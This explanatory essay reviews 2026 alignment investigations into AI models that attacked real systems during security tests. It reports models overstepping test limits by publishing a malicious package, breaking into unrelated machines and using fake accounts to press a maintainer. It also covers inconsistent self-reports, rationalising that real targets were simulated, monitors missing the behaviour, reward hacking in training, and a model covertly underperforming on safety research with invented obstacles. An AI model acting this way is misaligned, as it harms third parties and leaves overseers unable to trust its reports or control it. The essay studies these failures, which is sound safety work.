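Anthropic had read the models' reasoning, as Google DeepMind did, but had not yet tested whether the models' stated belief explained their actions. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems as a preliminary finding. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, revised the July explanation. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a readiness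 to keep pursuing a task even when this could harm others. Anthropic writes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", explaining that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

The September assessment covers four incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them.
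- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut it down on schedule. It went looking for the target on the internet and broke into an unrelated system, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task did not work, and the model eventually broke into someone else's machine.

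Anthropic missed the last of these in its first search and has studied it less closely. After finding it, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying and devotes most of its analysis to that one.

### Whether Mythos 5 misread the evidence

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed separate copies of the model each result that its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such a sign only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

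So Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. But the comparison alone doesn't prove bias, because the copies had not seen the false statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its instructions has a good reason to discount signs that they are wrong, at least for a while.

A made-up example shows why this excuse wears thin. Suppose a model begins with only a 1% belief that the internet is real, and then sees seven independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that it is real become

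(1 / 99) × 3⁷ ≈ 22 to 1

or about 96%. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, and most of what it saw pointed the same way. But it kept expanding its idea of the simulation to fit. After finding a number of genuine web domains, it wrote that this was a "very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and it treated the security companies' scanners as scripted actors in the exercise. If a simulation can imitate anything, no observation counts against it.

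The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on the plan to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. The false statement about internet access had been there from the start, so it can't explain why the model acknowledged the risk less often as the evidence for it grew.

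Other questions gave weaker hints. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. If two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believed. Still, Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

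### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, changing that belief should have changed its behaviour. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means editing the transcript at a chosen point and letting the model continue from there.

They made the edits just before the model committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of them, the same as before. In one continuation, it said it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and proceeded anyway.

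The July explanation was still partly right. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. The model's belief therefore affected its behaviour, but only certainty was enough to stop it, whereas a careful person would stop at a much lower probability of harming strangers.

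Another experiment suggests that the model misbehaved partly because it tended to continue what it was already doing. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the model read this reminder immediately before acting, it stopped 90% of the time. That fell to 55% with one turn of the model's own activity in between, and to 40% with three turns. The research model and Opus 4.7 both showed this pattern.

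But the three models did not fail for the same reason, as the edits that stopped them show:

| Model | How it described its targets | Edit with little or no effect | Edit that stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Signs that the internet was real | A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | Other competitors' targets, in a replica of the internet | A neutral remark placed in its reasoning | A statement in its reasoning that the target was real |
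| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | A record showing that the company was years old | A note from the operator forbidding access |

Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but assumed that it had permission, so telling it more firmly that the internet was real would not have helped. When the target system carried a notice that access was not allowed, the model acted against it in 23% of continuations instead of 69%, and nearly all of those remaining actions were read-only. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it always admitted that nobody had.

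The research model stopped by itself, which had made it seem the most responsible of the three, but resampling made the stop look more like luck. When the researchers reran the episode from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions had the same independent chance, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if the model tends to make the same choice each time, it might never stop.

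When new instructions let this model end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of losing its target. The model therefore attacked partly because it had no way to quit, which a test designer can easily provide.

These experiments have their own weaknesses. The edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it, and in longer continuations, another Claude model invented the tool results. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages.

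### What the activations added

The researchers also searched Mythos 5's activations for signs of unstated doubt about what it was writing. They used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text, and the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text.

The T-lens showed traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The model had written no such hedges. Of 234 actions in which the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment a simulation, 44 (19%) had NLA text indicating that something was real, although the surrounding reasoning did not raise that possibility. In one case, the model wrote that it was looking at a simulated payment page,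 while the NLA's text indicated that a real page had loaded.

Both results fit the idea that the model had unspoken doubts, but neither is strong evidence. The T-lens difference is only 3.4 percentage points. "Real" in an NLA's text may mean that a page is working properly, which is also true of pages in a good simulation. Anthropic does not report how often NLAs produce such text when an exercise really is simulated.

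The researchers then applied the NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its environment was simulated and its actions harmless. They repeated each reading five times and counted an answer only if at least three readings each contained ten or more tokens with text about rationalisation. 103 answers (4%) met this threshold, with text such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may accurately describe the visible text, since the model was arguing that it could continue.

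The researchers asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 had a stable rationalisation signal. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison rests on the 15 remaining answers, it provides almost no evidence, because at a rate of 10 in 210, a sample of 15 would contain no signals about half the time.

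Anthropic calls the white-box results for Mythos 5 weakly suggestive but inconclusive on their own. It trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. In July, the company had drawn wrong conclusions from the models' written reasoning. But by September, the researchers were treating the model's words as behaviour rather than as a report of its beliefs, and measuring how those words changed with the context, the question and the supposed audience.

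The white-box results therefore probably weren't needed to revise the July account. The gap between 79% and 1%, the contradictory answers and the resampling would have been enough reason to abandon it. Lindsey cites the assessment as an example of his interpretability team's growing investment in investigations, but the tools for reading activations supplied only a small part of the answer.

### What the investigation changed

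The clearest effect was to change the public account, which had described an operational failure and now described a failure of alignment as well. Most of the security changes came before that revision. By 31 August, Anthropic had added a classifier that ends a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and had written rules for outside testers. The rules require testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), which can turn out to be false. Anthropic would have needed better containment under either explanation, so that improvement can't be attributed to the revised one.

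The investigation did give Anthropic a reason to change its tests of the models themselves. The company's standard tests before release now include an exercise that has no permitted solution and takes place on a realistic but simulated internet. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all of these runs, the model had said, correctly this time, that at least part of its surroundings was fake, so the figures are hard to interpret.

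The explanation also exposed a weakness in monitoring. Anthropic runs a language model over transcripts afterwards to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. This monitor would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning from monitors would not be a good general solution, since the monitor caught the research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written it down. Anthropic plans to make the monitor more robust and has meanwhile added another classifier for this type of incident.

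The search for a cause in training was less successful. If training had rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common as training went on, but a classifier found mild forms of it in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. The model sometimes excused reckless acts in training by saying the setting was simulated, but this happened in only about 0.025% of episodes, mostly in computer tasks with no available solution. Many training environments really are simulated, so models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. This is plausible, but Anthropic has not shown that this assumption caused the incident.

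Anthropic did not find the origin of the problem, but it did find a training choice that probably made it worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included some early training environments in which the task is impossible and the model earns its reward by accepting that. The other left these out and also penalised unnecessary questions. This second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation, but staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, researchers resumed training from a midway point with more environments of this kind. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model scored 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving the environments out a mistake and is expanding this kind of training.

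Anthropic also suspects that flawed training environments, in which models can earn rewards by cheating, played a part. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 such environments, and in 38% of runs the variant carried out a simulated attack modelled on an incident involving OpenAI's models. Mythos 5 never did so in the same simulation. The experiment shows that cheating in training can lead to serious misconduct, but it is only indirect evidence about what happened to Mythos 5.

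Anthropic's audit before the release, which included extensive white-box work, had not revealed that Mythos 5 was misaligned to this degree. Anthropic had judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and showed some signs of being real and others of being simulated. Tools that read a model's activations can reveal only what the model computes in the situations testers put it in.

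### Two reports on one attack

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5. This time the testers had opened the internet connection on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

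The set-up was again partly to blame. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that faulty instructions had prohibited the intended route, so the model could hardly solve the exercise within the rules. In a statement quoted by The Record, AISI acknowledged that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident. Anthropic nevertheless called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

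The two organisations shared findings while they worked but published separate analyses on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) sets out AISI's evidence in more detail. Long tasks exceed what a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. The researchers edited this summary at a point just before the attack, inserting as many as 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test or that the model was on the live internet. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tool results, or asked it about the situation.

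After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even after 16 edits, it continued with the attack in all 25 samples. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25. Gemini had always complied once its instructions were clear, so unclear instructions can explain only part of what Mythos 5 did.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

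Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is common in projects run by people. In 12%, it cited the date being in 2026, which was the correct year. Less capable Anthropic models used fewer such arguments, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them. All the clearly invalid arguments also favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue. This pattern is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and bad arguments for that true conclusion would be easier to overlook.

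AISI calls this motivated reasoning. It suspects that training rewarded conclusions that help to complete tasks, but it had too little information about the training to check. Anthropic had reached a very similar diagnosis in September about the other Mythos 5 incident. AISI based its diagnosis on the model's actions, written reasoning and answers, which is another reason to think that the investigators did not need activations to recognise the problem.

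Anthropic and AISI interpret the newer models' better results differently. AISI built 100 simulated exercises to measure how often models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it can't confidently credit alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs.

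A model in these exercises may attack more freely than it would in real life if it suspects that its targets are fake, but it may behave better if it suspects that someone is testing its alignment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it also stated that its tool results were made up, so its real tendency is hard to estimate. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but this may not be a sign of restraint, because the reasons it gave for stopping were mainly practical obstacles.

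AISI's caution is justified. Anthropic's best evidence for the effect of training is the experiment that lowered the score for biased reasoning, but it too measured behaviour in simulations, and the extra training may have made the model better at recognising them. More tests of the same kind won't settle this. Researchers could use steering to suppress the newer models' recognition of alignment tests, as Anthropic does in its release audits, and then repeat the exercises. If the attacks returned, and steering in unrelated directions didn't also bring them back, that would support AISI's explanation. Researchers couldn't get this evidence from the model's words and actions alone, because steering requires access to its internals.

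### Poor work on safety research

The harmful act in these incidents was visible in the transcripts. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a failure that is much easier to overlook. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when helping with safety research, sometimes dropped working solutions or made up obstacles without saying that it was holding back.

A poor result can simply mean that a task is hard. To rule this out, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed practically no difference. Since the tasks were otherwise alike, this is good evidence that their stated purpose affected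 how well GPT-6 Astra did them.

The reason is less certain. The drop was correlated with ethical doubts in the model, and some of the tasks would make anyone hesitate, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. But the correlation doesn't show that the doubts caused the poor work. To find out, researchers would have to remove the doubts, by rewording the task or steering the model, and see whether the gap closed.

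OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, but it could not identify the exact cause, so it doesn't yet know which part of the training to change. It can still use matched tasks to check whether a later model has the same fault.
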